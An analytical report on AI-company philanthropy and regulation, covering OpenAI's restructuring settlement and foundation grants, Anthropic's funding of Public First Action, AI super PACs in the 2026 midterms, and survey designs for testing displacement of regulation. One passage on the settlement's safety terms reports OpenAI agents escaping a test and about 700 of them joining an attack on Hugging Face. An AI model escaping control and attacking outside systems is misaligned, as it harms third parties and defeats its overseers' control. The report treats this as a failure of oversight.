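The foundation's stake, about a quarter of the company, was also part of the completed restructuring, but OpenAI has only promised to spend some of it, with no binding schedule. On the day of the settlement, it pledged $25 billion for health research and for "AI resilience", meaning technical work that helps society cope with AI's risks. California can't sue OpenAI under the agreement for spending that money slowly.

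Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates that had opposed the restructuring, called the outcome contrary to the charity's mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal, and counted 20 concessions (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). So two elected officials still demanded terms the company hadn't first offered, even though they had just heard promises of a giant charity. They might have demanded more without those promises. But officials had leverage over OpenAI mainly because it had begun as a charity, and no state had similar grounds to negotiate with an AI company that had always been a business.

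### Whether the safety terms are working

The safety committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model's release, and that its requests for information had delayed other releases. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomed this in a September review of the settlement, although the public still doesn't know which models were involved or why.

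The review expresses more concern about the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside the company knows whether they told the safety committee. The committee's members are part-time, and the review found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though the nonprofit had hired people to make grants.

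By September OpenAI also hadn't named the second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano joined the safety committee and will observe the company's board without a vote. His appointment satisfies the wording of the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which calls for two directors who don't serve on the company's board. California's agreement requires a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano doesn't qualify, but Bonta would probably gain little by insisting on that reading.

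Not For Private Gain also shows how a company's promises can change once breaking them can bring legal penalties. In its voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will stop developing a model further if it reaches a critical level of danger in certain areas. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53, which can penalize developers for breaking their own published safety rules. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. It mostly covers models released to the public, whereas the older document also covers models used inside the company.

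The critics fairly call the legal version watered down, but companies have good reason to be careful about what they put in a legally enforceable document, and a narrow rule with penalties may protect people better than a broad one without them. The older framework is also still in place. OpenAI slowed some of its training in August 2026 because a new model, Astra, was approaching the critical level in hacking. Still, the comparison suggests that legislators should write the important duties into law instead of enforcing whatever a company chooses to promise.

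### The foundation's grants so far

OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024. In December 2025, two months after the settlement, the foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 community groups, from the $50 million fund that the commission had recommended. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation in California, called this "an embarrassingly small amount" for such a rich organisation.

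In March 2026 the foundation promised to grant at least $1 billion over the following year. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, presented this in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) as the start of putting the foundation's new resources to work. In December, IT之家 reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants, which suggests that it will keep its promise, at least if approvals count.

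OpenAI has given no deadline for spending the $25 billion, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year. Much of the foundation's wealth is in shares of a company that isn't yet publicly traded, so the foundation can't easily sell enough to spend $25 billion at once. Yet Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026. If he is right, a foundation meant to help society prepare for that technology will have spent very little beforehand.

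The community grants are a small part of the total but reach many places. A second round, announced in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. These nonprofits work in areas such as housing assistance, the arts and local journalism. They can spend the money as they wish and don't have to use OpenAI's products. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* found that corporate foundations give more to charities in a congressional district when its representative joins a committee that matters to the company. Some of OpenAI's grants resemble those gifts, but nobody has tested whether they follow the same pattern. The foundation's planned medical research fits that pattern much less well.

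### The charge that the foundation is a distraction

Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's richest charities. Now what?* (2026) reports that critics describe the donations as a distraction. While OpenAI's foundation was making its first grants, the company made a deal with the Pentagon, fought state AI laws and tested advertising on users who don't pay. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, doubts that the foundation will ever make a decision that hurts the company. She told the Chronicle that the foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", however much it spent.

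Taylor answers that the company's success funds the charity, because the foundation's shares become more valuable as OpenAI grows. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark similarly uses its control of drug companies to fund research. Critics reply that the Danish foundation's board is fully independent, whereas the OpenAI Foundation shared all but one of its directors with the company when the Chronicle reported in January. Taylor's argument also does not address who would stop the company from doing something profitable but dangerous.

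The charge is more persuasive about the foundation than about the public. Taylor, who testified in the same trial as Kolter, said that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". But under the settlement, the nonprofit's committee can halt a release. If the nonprofit's chair sees it mainly as a source of grants, its staff may neglect this oversight, which only the nonprofit can provide. Its early hiring also favored grantmaking.

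Claims that the grants have silenced critics are weaker. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000 with no limits on advocacy beyond those in tax law. It stayed in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition and said it would keep urging the foundation to give more. That request concerns charity rather than AI law, but the coalition had always been concerned mainly with charitable assets. Some observers made a sharper complaint about a $2 million programme for research on AI's harms, calling it "grantwashing" because it could tie researchers financially to the company they were studying while leaving the largest risks unaddressed.

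Not For Private Gain also raises the possibility that the foundation pays for things OpenAI would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have paid for their partnerships with company money. If OpenAI would have joined anyway, the foundation's contribution saved the company money and added nothing for workers.

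### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the San Francisco Foundation, a member of Eyes on OpenAI. It asked for internal communications about their organising and funding, and looked for ties to Elon Musk. Musk, an early donor to OpenAI who now runs a rival AI business, was suing to challenge the restructuring. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing whether he was secretly paying for the campaign against it.

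The requests went beyond the lawsuit in at least one case. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that campaigned for SB 53, said in October 2025 that while California was still deciding on the bill, OpenAI had also demanded his communications about it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that the company wanted to know who was funding the group. His reply explains the questions about Encode's funding better than the demand for communications about SB 53.

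Advocates saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Ross, who had served on OpenAI's own commission, called them "distressing". Within months, OpenAI had both funded and subpoenaed members of the same coalition. In the preemption model, grants to campaigners lower the cost of organising, and a subpoena raises it, because even a group with nothing to hide has to pay lawyers and search its files.

The subpoenas didn't stop the loudest critics. California enacted SB 53 that autumn, and Calvin is one of the five people who signed the September 2026 review of the settlement. The effect on smaller groups is harder to see, because a charity that reads about the subpoenas and decides to stay out of AI policy has no reason to tell anyone.

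### The child safety ballot measure

California lets campaigners put a proposed law to voters if they collect enough signatures. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed one to protect children who use AI chatbots, and OpenAI filed a competing measure. In January 2026 they merged the two, and OpenAI committed $10 million to the campaign. The joint measure would have made companies estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and submit to independent safety audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children.

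The merged measure would have set binding rules, so OpenAI's money can't have replaced law with charity; it was paying for regulation of the company's own product. But a company that funds a campaign also gets a say in its demands. If Common Sense Media could have won a stricter law by itself, the merger displaced that law, but the merger may have been the best result available if OpenAI would otherwise have spent the $10 million on defeating the stricter measure. Parents who heard only that a children's group supported the measure also needed to know that OpenAI was funding it, because they might then have read it more carefully.

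### Taxes and a public wealth fund

AI companies have also proposed public measures that would cost them money, which counts against the view that they use charity to avoid such measures. Amodei's January 2026 essay called for taxes that might fall on AI companies in particular. In April, an OpenAI paper proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the gains from AI.

However, a proposal costs a company nothing until a government adopts it, so a company can safely recommend a tax that it expects Congress to reject. OpenAI would provide better evidence if it lobbied for the fund as hard as it lobbies against state AI laws. Meanwhile, its president was funding a super PAC to influence AI policy. A tax or a wealth fund also doesn't make a model safer. Companies that propose them may strengthen the demand for sharing AI's profits without strengthening the demand for mandatory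 testing or limits on development.

Government ownership of AI companies could weaken the demand for strict safety laws. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5 percent stake. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, its stake would be worth about $43 billion, far more than the OpenAI Foundation has promised to charity. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't said whether it would issue new shares or use existing ones, possibly the foundation's. If the shares came from the foundation, the charity would lose almost a fifth of its stake, while OpenAI's other investors would lose nothing.

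The government would then own part of the companies it is supposed to regulate. A law that halved OpenAI's value would immediately take about $21 billion off the government's stake, and opponents could quote that figure on the day of the vote. Governments already pass laws that reduce the company profits they tax, but that lost revenue appears gradually.

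## AI money spent on demanding regulation

Some AI money pays for campaigns that demand binding regulation, which is the strongest evidence against the view that AI philanthropy displaces demand for regulation. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, and Anthropic's staff gave to candidates who had written AI laws. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a rival network of super PACs that supports light regulation. The overall effect depends on the money on both sides and on which laws the pro-regulation campaigns demand.

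### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

A former Democratic congressman, Brad Carson, and a former Republican one, Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million on 12 February, it named four priorities that the group would pursue:

- transparency rules for the companies that build the most powerful models
- a federal framework for AI, with no override of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
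- export controls on AI chips
- targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) and Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) both wrongly described the gift as election money. The mistake was understandable because Public First and its affiliates were about to run ads for two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts, and according to The Spokesman-Review the group had not disclosed how much it had raised beyond Anthropic's $20 million.

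Anthropic had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed this two months later, after Transformer asked whether the gift broke a law against political contributions by government contractors. When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million on 21 July, it publicly stated a broader limit, that neither gift may be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

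The limit still leaves room for advertisements that look a lot like campaigning. Public First Action ran one that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call and urge him to stand strong for AI safeguards. The ad didn't tell anyone how to vote, so it may not count as political activity under the tax rules.

Anthropic's money can also indirectly help Public First Action's election work. A 501(c)(4) may campaign in elections if that isn't its main activity, which groups usually take to mean less than half of their spending. If the group spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections and still stay under half.

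Public First Action also has other donors. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). After its July gift, Anthropic's share was at most about 40 percent. In the second quarter alone, the group gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

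Most of the other donors are unknown, because a 501(c)(4) needn't name them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out the irony of not naming them when the group's leading demand of AI companies is transparency. Carson has said the donors include employees of OpenAI and Google, but voters can't check how much of the money came from AI fortunes.

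Transformer also argues that the confusion about Anthropic's gift probably helped the group, because politicians who believed a very rich company would defend them had less to fear from supporting AI laws. If so, the gift supported regulation partly because politicians thought it could pay for election spending, which it was never allowed to do.

### Donations from staff

By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations directly to candidates, worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average donor gave more than $12,500, which implies only about 70 donors. OpenAI employees gave more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work on safety.

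About a third of the Anthropic money went to two Democrats running for Congress. Alex Bores, who received $186,000, was the main author of New York's RAISE Act. Scott Wiener, who received more than $110,000, wrote California's SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, which failed. These sums are small next to a super PAC's, but a candidate can spend direct donations on staff or rallies, whereas a super PAC can't coordinate with the campaign.

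These 70 donors evidently didn't feel that they had done their part by pledging shares to charity, although research on moral licensing suggests that employees who pledge might. But people who give thousands of dollars to politicians are unlikely to be typical of the staff.

At OpenAI, employees' objections may have mattered more than their money. The super PAC Leading the Future had said that Greg Brockman and his wife Anna would give it $50 million. They gave $25 million, and in June Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more, because the super PAC had become a distraction for people at the company. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees had criticised the first gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, an opposing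 super PAC. The $25 million that Brockman withheld was about 125 times that amount.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants one national law that would override state AI laws. It has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that 99 percent came from four people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave $12.5 million each.

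Only the Brockmans' share clearly comes from an AI fortune. Andreessen and Horowitz made much of their money in older technology, though their firm now invests heavily in AI. On the other side, Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, in addition to Anthropic's $40 million. So most of the disclosed money that AI companies and their executives gave to these two networks went to the side that wants more regulation. That isn't true of the industry as a whole, because Meta has committed tens of millions of dollars to its own super PACs.

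Supporters of regulation also outspent its opponents in the 2026 midterms, which few people had expected. Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions* counts $72.3 million in direct spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November, of which $44.4 million came from groups that want stronger rules and $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side. Another tracker, quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), puts the total at $79 million. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

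Much of the $44.4 million came from outside the AI industry. The Guardrails Alliance draws on teachers' unions as well as tech workers, and a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple funded another group. Some donors gave in response to Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) that he stepped in because politicians might otherwise be afraid to speak. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave Public First's super PACs $500,000, told Transformer that Leading the Future had motivated him in particular. In the preemption model, money spent against regulation should make campaigning for it harder, but here it also led some people to fund the campaigners.

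Leading the Future's advertisements probably did little to change voters' views on AI, since many barely mentioned it. One called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China (Texas Tribune, 2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that in Utah the same network praised a Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA". The network appears to have been trying to win the goodwill of future legislators while avoiding a public argument about AI that it might lose.

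The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, objects to both sides. Its *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds Anthropic's money to that of OpenAI's leaders and their investors, for a total of more than $180 million, and describes the industry as trying to write its own rules. The total is a poor guide to what either campaign wants, since the two oppose each other, but it is a fair measure of how much more political speech these donors can fund than anyone else, a disparity Reich also objected to in foundations.

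### What the elections changed

The most expensive fight over an AI law was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had written the law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the district was choosing between two supporters of regulation.

The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He instead attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He plans to keep working on AI policy. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November.

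Leading the Future mostly avoided close races after the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centres. Leading the Future then lost all three competitive general elections it entered. But most of the Republicans backed by Public First also lost, and the Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, so party mattered more than AI money.

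Voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These measures are the closest thing to a public vote on limiting AI development, though voters may have been thinking of electricity bills and noise rather than dangerous models. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, caution that more people cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

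Politicians' conclusions about the election results may affect AI law more than the results themselves. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Donald Trump's first press secretary, urged Republicans to put AI safety into law before 2028. His article, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, appeared in the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet that had run attacks on AI safety donors a few months earlier.

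### Who asks for which laws

Campaigners for "AI regulation" want very different things. The main American proposals rank as follows, from disclosure to limits on development. The descriptions of the three federal bills draw on Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

| Measure | Main provisions | Place on the scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers must test the largest models, be able to shut them down, and answer in court for catastrophic harm | Mandatory testing and liability | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
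| SB 53 (California) | Developers must publish safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents | Disclosure | Newsom signed it in 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as SB 53; an earlier version banned the release of unreasonably risky models | Disclosure | Governor Kathy Hochul signed the milder version in 2025 |
| Federal preemption | One national law overrides state AI laws | Depends on what the national law requires | An attempt to freeze state laws failed in 2025 |
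| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator evaluates models and can block dangerous ones, but there are no binding safety standards | Mandatory testing, roughly | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator must approve advanced models before release | Approval before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies, developers pay for harm to third parties, and the government can limit how fast capabilities grow | Liability and limits on development | Discussion draft |

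A group's funding source is only loosely related to the regulation it demands. Some groups rely on donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn, whose wealth predates the AI boom but who invested in Anthropic. The next table lists these groups separately from those that depend on AI company money.

| Organisation | Main source of money | Positions | Strongest demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI company | Sought milder enforcement in SB 1047, then leaned towards the bill; endorsed SB 53; welcomed the final RAISE Act; opposes preemption unless federal safeguards are stronger | Mandatory testing, with a government power to block deployment |
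| OpenAI | AI company | Opposed SB 1047; wanted SB 53 to accept compliance with federal or EU rules; welcomed the final RAISE Act; prefers a federal framework | Approval before release, in 2023 |
| Leading the Future | AI investors and the Brockmans | Spent against the RAISE Act's author; wants preemption | Some safeguards, under one national law |
| Public First Action | Anthropic and mostly undisclosed donors | Its super PACs backed the authors of SB 53 and the RAISE Act; opposes preemption unless federal safeguards are stronger | Disclosure, with targeted rules on weapons and cyberattacks |
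| Center for AI Safety | Large grants from Moskovitz's funder | Its advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047 | Mandatory testing and liability |
| Economic Security California Action | Foundations and individuals | Co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 | Mandatory testing and liability |
| Public Citizen | Members and foundations; refuses company money | Opposes preemption; sued to stop the development of the most advanced models | Limits on development |

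The three federal bills are too new for everyone's position to be known. But in its July announcement, Anthropic asked for the government to have a way to stop a dangerous model, which all three bills include. Leading the Future has less reason to support them, because none would override stronger state laws.

### Whether the money favours disclosure

A subtler version of the displacement charge is that AI money increases the demand for regulation but favours the mildest kind. Anthropic's February priorities fit this well. Transparency came first, and the only other duties for AI developers concerned two specific dangers.

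The contest between the two networks may also have narrowed the debate. Both support some safeguards. They differ most over preemption, and even there they partly agree, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website. A voter who followed only their advertising would learn of two choices: keeping state disclosure laws or replacing them with a national one.

The history of California's SB 1047 gives the charge some further support. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, and legislators removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic's involvement weakened the bill and may also have made it easier to pass. But Anthropic was bargaining as a company the bill would regulate, not as a donor to Public First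 Action, which didn't exist yet.

Newsom's veto explains the move to disclosure better than any donation does. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act were both law before Anthropic first gave to the group in February 2026. The legislators who wrote them had asked for more and accepted what their governors would sign. Anthropic's employees then gave the most to those two legislators, which would be odd if the donors had wanted to avoid strict laws.

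Anthropic's own requests have also become stronger since Jack Clark opposed licensing in 2023. In July 2026 the company said transparency alone was not enough and developers should have to test dangerous models and submit them to independent evaluation. It wanted governments to be able to punish unsafe practices with civil penalties and "slow or block the deployment" of models that could cause a catastrophe.

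Such a power is weaker than requiring approval before release, because the company can go ahead unless the regulator acts in time. Delays and staff shortages therefore make release more likely. The proposal also applies to deploying models and would not stop a company from training a more powerful one. As with OpenAI's proposed wealth fund, lobbying for a bill such as the MONITOR Act would be better evidence than an announcement.

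The charge is most convincing about liability. Anthropic, the largest known donor on the side demanding regulation, doesn't ask for liability in either of its announcements, and civil penalties are no substitute. If a chemical plant explodes because a model gave bad instructions, a penalty goes to the state, and only if the developer broke a rule. Liability could make the developer compensate the people who were hurt, even if no regulator had thought of a rule for the case. Leading the Future, on the other side, wants a federal framework that would override stronger state rules on liability, according to Citation Needed.

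This neglect of liability would count as displacement only if someone would otherwise have campaigned for it. Two of SB 1047's sponsors had campaigned for it before Anthropic's money arrived. If they now spend their time defending disclosure laws against preemption, the threat from Leading the Future is a more likely reason than the gifts to Public First Action.

### Groups that ask for a halt

Some money from donors with AI investments reaches groups that want to stop AI development. In late 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, offered to match $1.6 million in donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which calls for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until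 scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has helped fund both an AI company and the campaign to stop such companies. His example shows that owning AI shares doesn't rule out funding a halt. But he made his first fortune before the AI boom, and the Future of Life Institute's largest gift came from a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so both groups could probably have survived without the boom.

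AI safety campaigners also disagree among themselves. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute in November 2026 over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developers ahead. An Anthropic shareholder who thinks Anthropic is the most responsible developer can get richer if the second strategy succeeds. Many people hold that view for other reasons, but people will probably voice it more often in a field that receives billions from Anthropic's staff.

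The boldest recent demand to halt AI development came from outside AI philanthropy. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, the Claims Journal reported that month. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

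Public Citizen says it takes no money from companies or governments and is funded by individuals and foundations, so AI companies aren't paying for its part in the lawsuit. However, its policy wouldn't rule out a gift from a rich AI employee and doesn't bind the other plaintiffs. Anthropic is a defendant despite having given $40 million for AI safeguards. Its gifts haven't persuaded these plaintiffs to accept disclosure alone, and its executives' warnings about AI gave them material for the case.

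Independence from AI money also made the lawsuit easier to bring. A group that hoped for grants from Anthropic's staff could still have asked Congress for mandatory testing, which Anthropic wants too, but it would have been more hesitant to ask a judge to stop Anthropic's research six days before the company priced its shares.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Many conservatives have the opposite complaint, that AI safety money produces too much regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting startups. Joe Grogan, who advised Trump on domestic policy during his first term, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left* (2026) that state AI rules could burden small firms with costs that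 rich incumbents can easily bear.

Grogan thinks Claude Corps will strengthen nonprofits that already lean left. He also thinks a company builds political influence that will outlast its products when it seeks favours from regulators while supplying nonprofits with staff and software. Like Buffett, he suspects that the gifts serve the giver, but he fears that they will strengthen groups that ask for more government, whereas Buffett feared that giving would keep the public quiet.

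The economic argument is sound in general. Suppose complying with an AI law costs any developer $5 million a year. That is 5 percent of revenue for a startup that earns $100 million, and 0.01 percent for a company that earns $50 billion. The large company could support the law simply because it hurts smaller rivals.

Anthropic replies that the laws it backs do not burden small rivals. In February it said that transparency rules should apply only to the developers of the most powerful models, and that effective governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". Amodei had answered Sacks the same way, pointing to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. That law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the startup in the example would pay almost nothing to comply.

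This is a good answer for SB 53, but a weaker one for some of Anthropic's other requests. The company also wants tighter export controls on chips and action against the copying of American models. Both would hold back Chinese developers, whose cheap models compete with Claude. There are serious security reasons for these policies, and many people with no shares in Anthropic support them. But they match Anthropic's commercial interests much more closely than transparency rules do. Public First's advertisements for Ricketts promoted his support for export controls. Grogan thinks the Chinese threat is real and objects to special protection for incumbents.

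A company that wanted to capture its regulator would be most tempted by a rule requiring approval before release, since an incumbent with a licence gains from every month a rival spends waiting for one. Exempting small companies would help startups less under this rule, because they would need approval as soon as they built a model powerful enough to compete. Anthropic has asked for a power to block models but not for licences, which is one reason to doubt that capture is its main aim.

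### Why capture and displacement conflict

For any one rule, displacement and capture make opposite predictions:

*displacement: demand with the donations < demand without them*

*capture through support: demand with the donations > demand without them*

Someone who blames Anthropic's influence for SB 53 has to accept that the influence increased the demand for binding regulation, even if the regulation was bad, so they can't also claim that it weakened that demand.

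Critics on the left and right can both be right about different rules, since donations might increase the demand for disclosure and reduce the demand for liability. They can also both be right about different parts of one law. Suppose donations lead campaigners to win a law with expensive audits and small fines instead of one with simple tests and large fines. Small rivals struggle to pay for the audits, as Grogan would expect, while large companies have little reason to fear the fines, as Buffett's followers would expect. The donations have then strengthened the demand for audits and weakened the demand for fines, and asking only whether they strengthened the demand for "regulation" would hide both effects.

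## Evidence that would tell displacement from support

To find out whether AI money displaces or supports regulation, a researcher has to pick one rule, such as mandatory testing, and estimate how much demand it would have had without the money. Most of the facts people cite in this dispute are of little help in making that estimate.

### What each explanation predicts

Displacement, support and regulatory capture lead to different predictions about five things researchers can observe. The last column lists facts that fit all three explanations and so can't distinguish between them.

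| What to observe | Displacement | Support | Regulatory capture | Fits all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | People who learn of a gift want less binding regulation | They want more | They want more of the rules the company backs | Most people want AI regulation |
| Grantees' positions | Funded groups soften their demands compared with similar unfunded groups | Funded groups strengthen theirs | Funded groups adopt rules that burden the donor's rivals | Grantees agree with their donors |
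| Timing of gifts | Gifts arrive when a strict law looks likely, and the campaign for it then fades | Gifts arrive before campaigns grow | Gifts arrive while officials are writing rules that affect rivals | Gifts increase when the public is worried about AI |
| Strength of demands | Campaigners move from liability or limits on development towards disclosure | They move the other way | They move towards rules that only large companies can afford | Campaigners ask for a disclosure law |
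| Company lobbying | The company opposes binding rules and cites its good works | It lobbies for rules that cost it at least as much as its rivals | It lobbies for rules that cost its rivals more | The company says it welcomes regulation |

The timing of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund does not help distinguish displacement from support. Anthropic announced the fund when, as Rao reported, reactions to AI were growing more negative. A company might do that to calm the public, because it shared the public's worries, or because it wanted friends in government before Congress wrote the rules.

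Support and capture both increase demand for a rule, so the best way to tell them apart is to see whether the company loses interest in the rule once legislators exempt its smaller rivals.

The results can also differ from row to row. A gift might leave public opinion unchanged while making a think tank more cautious, so no single study could settle the whole dispute. The four designs below test different parts of it.

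### Telling some people about a pledge

A survey experiment could test whether AI philanthropy satisfies the public. It would work like this:

1. Recruit a large sample of adults and divide them into two groups at random.
2. Give both groups the same short description of an AI company. Tell only one group that the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares.
3. Ask everyone whether the government should require disclosure, testing, liability, approval before release and limits on development, with a separate question for each.
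4. Offer everyone a chance to act, for example by signing a petition.
5. Ask the same people again a few weeks later.

Because chance decides who hears about the pledge, any difference between the groups beyond random noise must come from hearing about it.

The environmental surveys by Malhotra and colleagues are a model for the questions. Before asking for an opinion on banning bluefin tuna, they gave respondents one reason for the ban, low fish stocks, and one against it, lost jobs. An AI survey could do the same, but use a real pledge instead of an imaginary one and tell a third group that the pledge is revocable.

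For the later steps, researchers could borrow measures from *Superstar Billionaires* (Perez-Truglia and Yusof 2024), the registered plan for an experiment on billionaires and taxes. Perez-Truglia and Yusof planned to ask participants to sign a petition, donate to a group that campaigns for fair taxes, and say how much they would pay for a backpack with the logo of a billionaire's company. They also planned a second survey two weeks later and expected about 65 percent of participants to return.

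The survey has to be large, because the effect may be small. Suppose 70 percent of people who don't hear about the pledge support mandatory testing, and 67 percent of those who do. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (the power), and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). These choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula:

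*people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.67, the required sample is 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,760 people per group. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, split in half, could reliably detect only a fall of roughly 8 points or more.

A starting point of 70 percent is realistic. When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, it cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI.

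Any fall in support may be smaller than even 3 points. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a repeat of an experiment by Malhotra and his co-authors, in which a promise by a whole industry had reduced support for strict rules by 7 to 21 points among environmentalists and officials. The repeat found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, which was only marginally significant. The researchers also tested realistic pledges by Coca-Cola and Walmart alongside real bills, and concluded that such pledges probably have no meaningful effect on public support for regulation.

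This is a serious problem for the claim that good works satisfy the public, since the original experiments were some of the best evidence for it. If an AI pledge lowered support only from 70 to 68 percent, researchers would need about 8,400 people per group to detect it. Finding no effect in a smaller study would be weak evidence that support hadn't fallen, so the researchers should report the largest fall their data can rule out.

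*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found no significant link between trusting technology firms and supporting AI regulation. If a better reputation weakened the demand for regulation, people who trusted the firms should have supported regulation less. But people who trust technology firms may differ from others in ways that hide this effect. On average, respondents preferred government authority to private authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. A pledge could therefore weaken the demand for regulation more in Brazil than in the United States.

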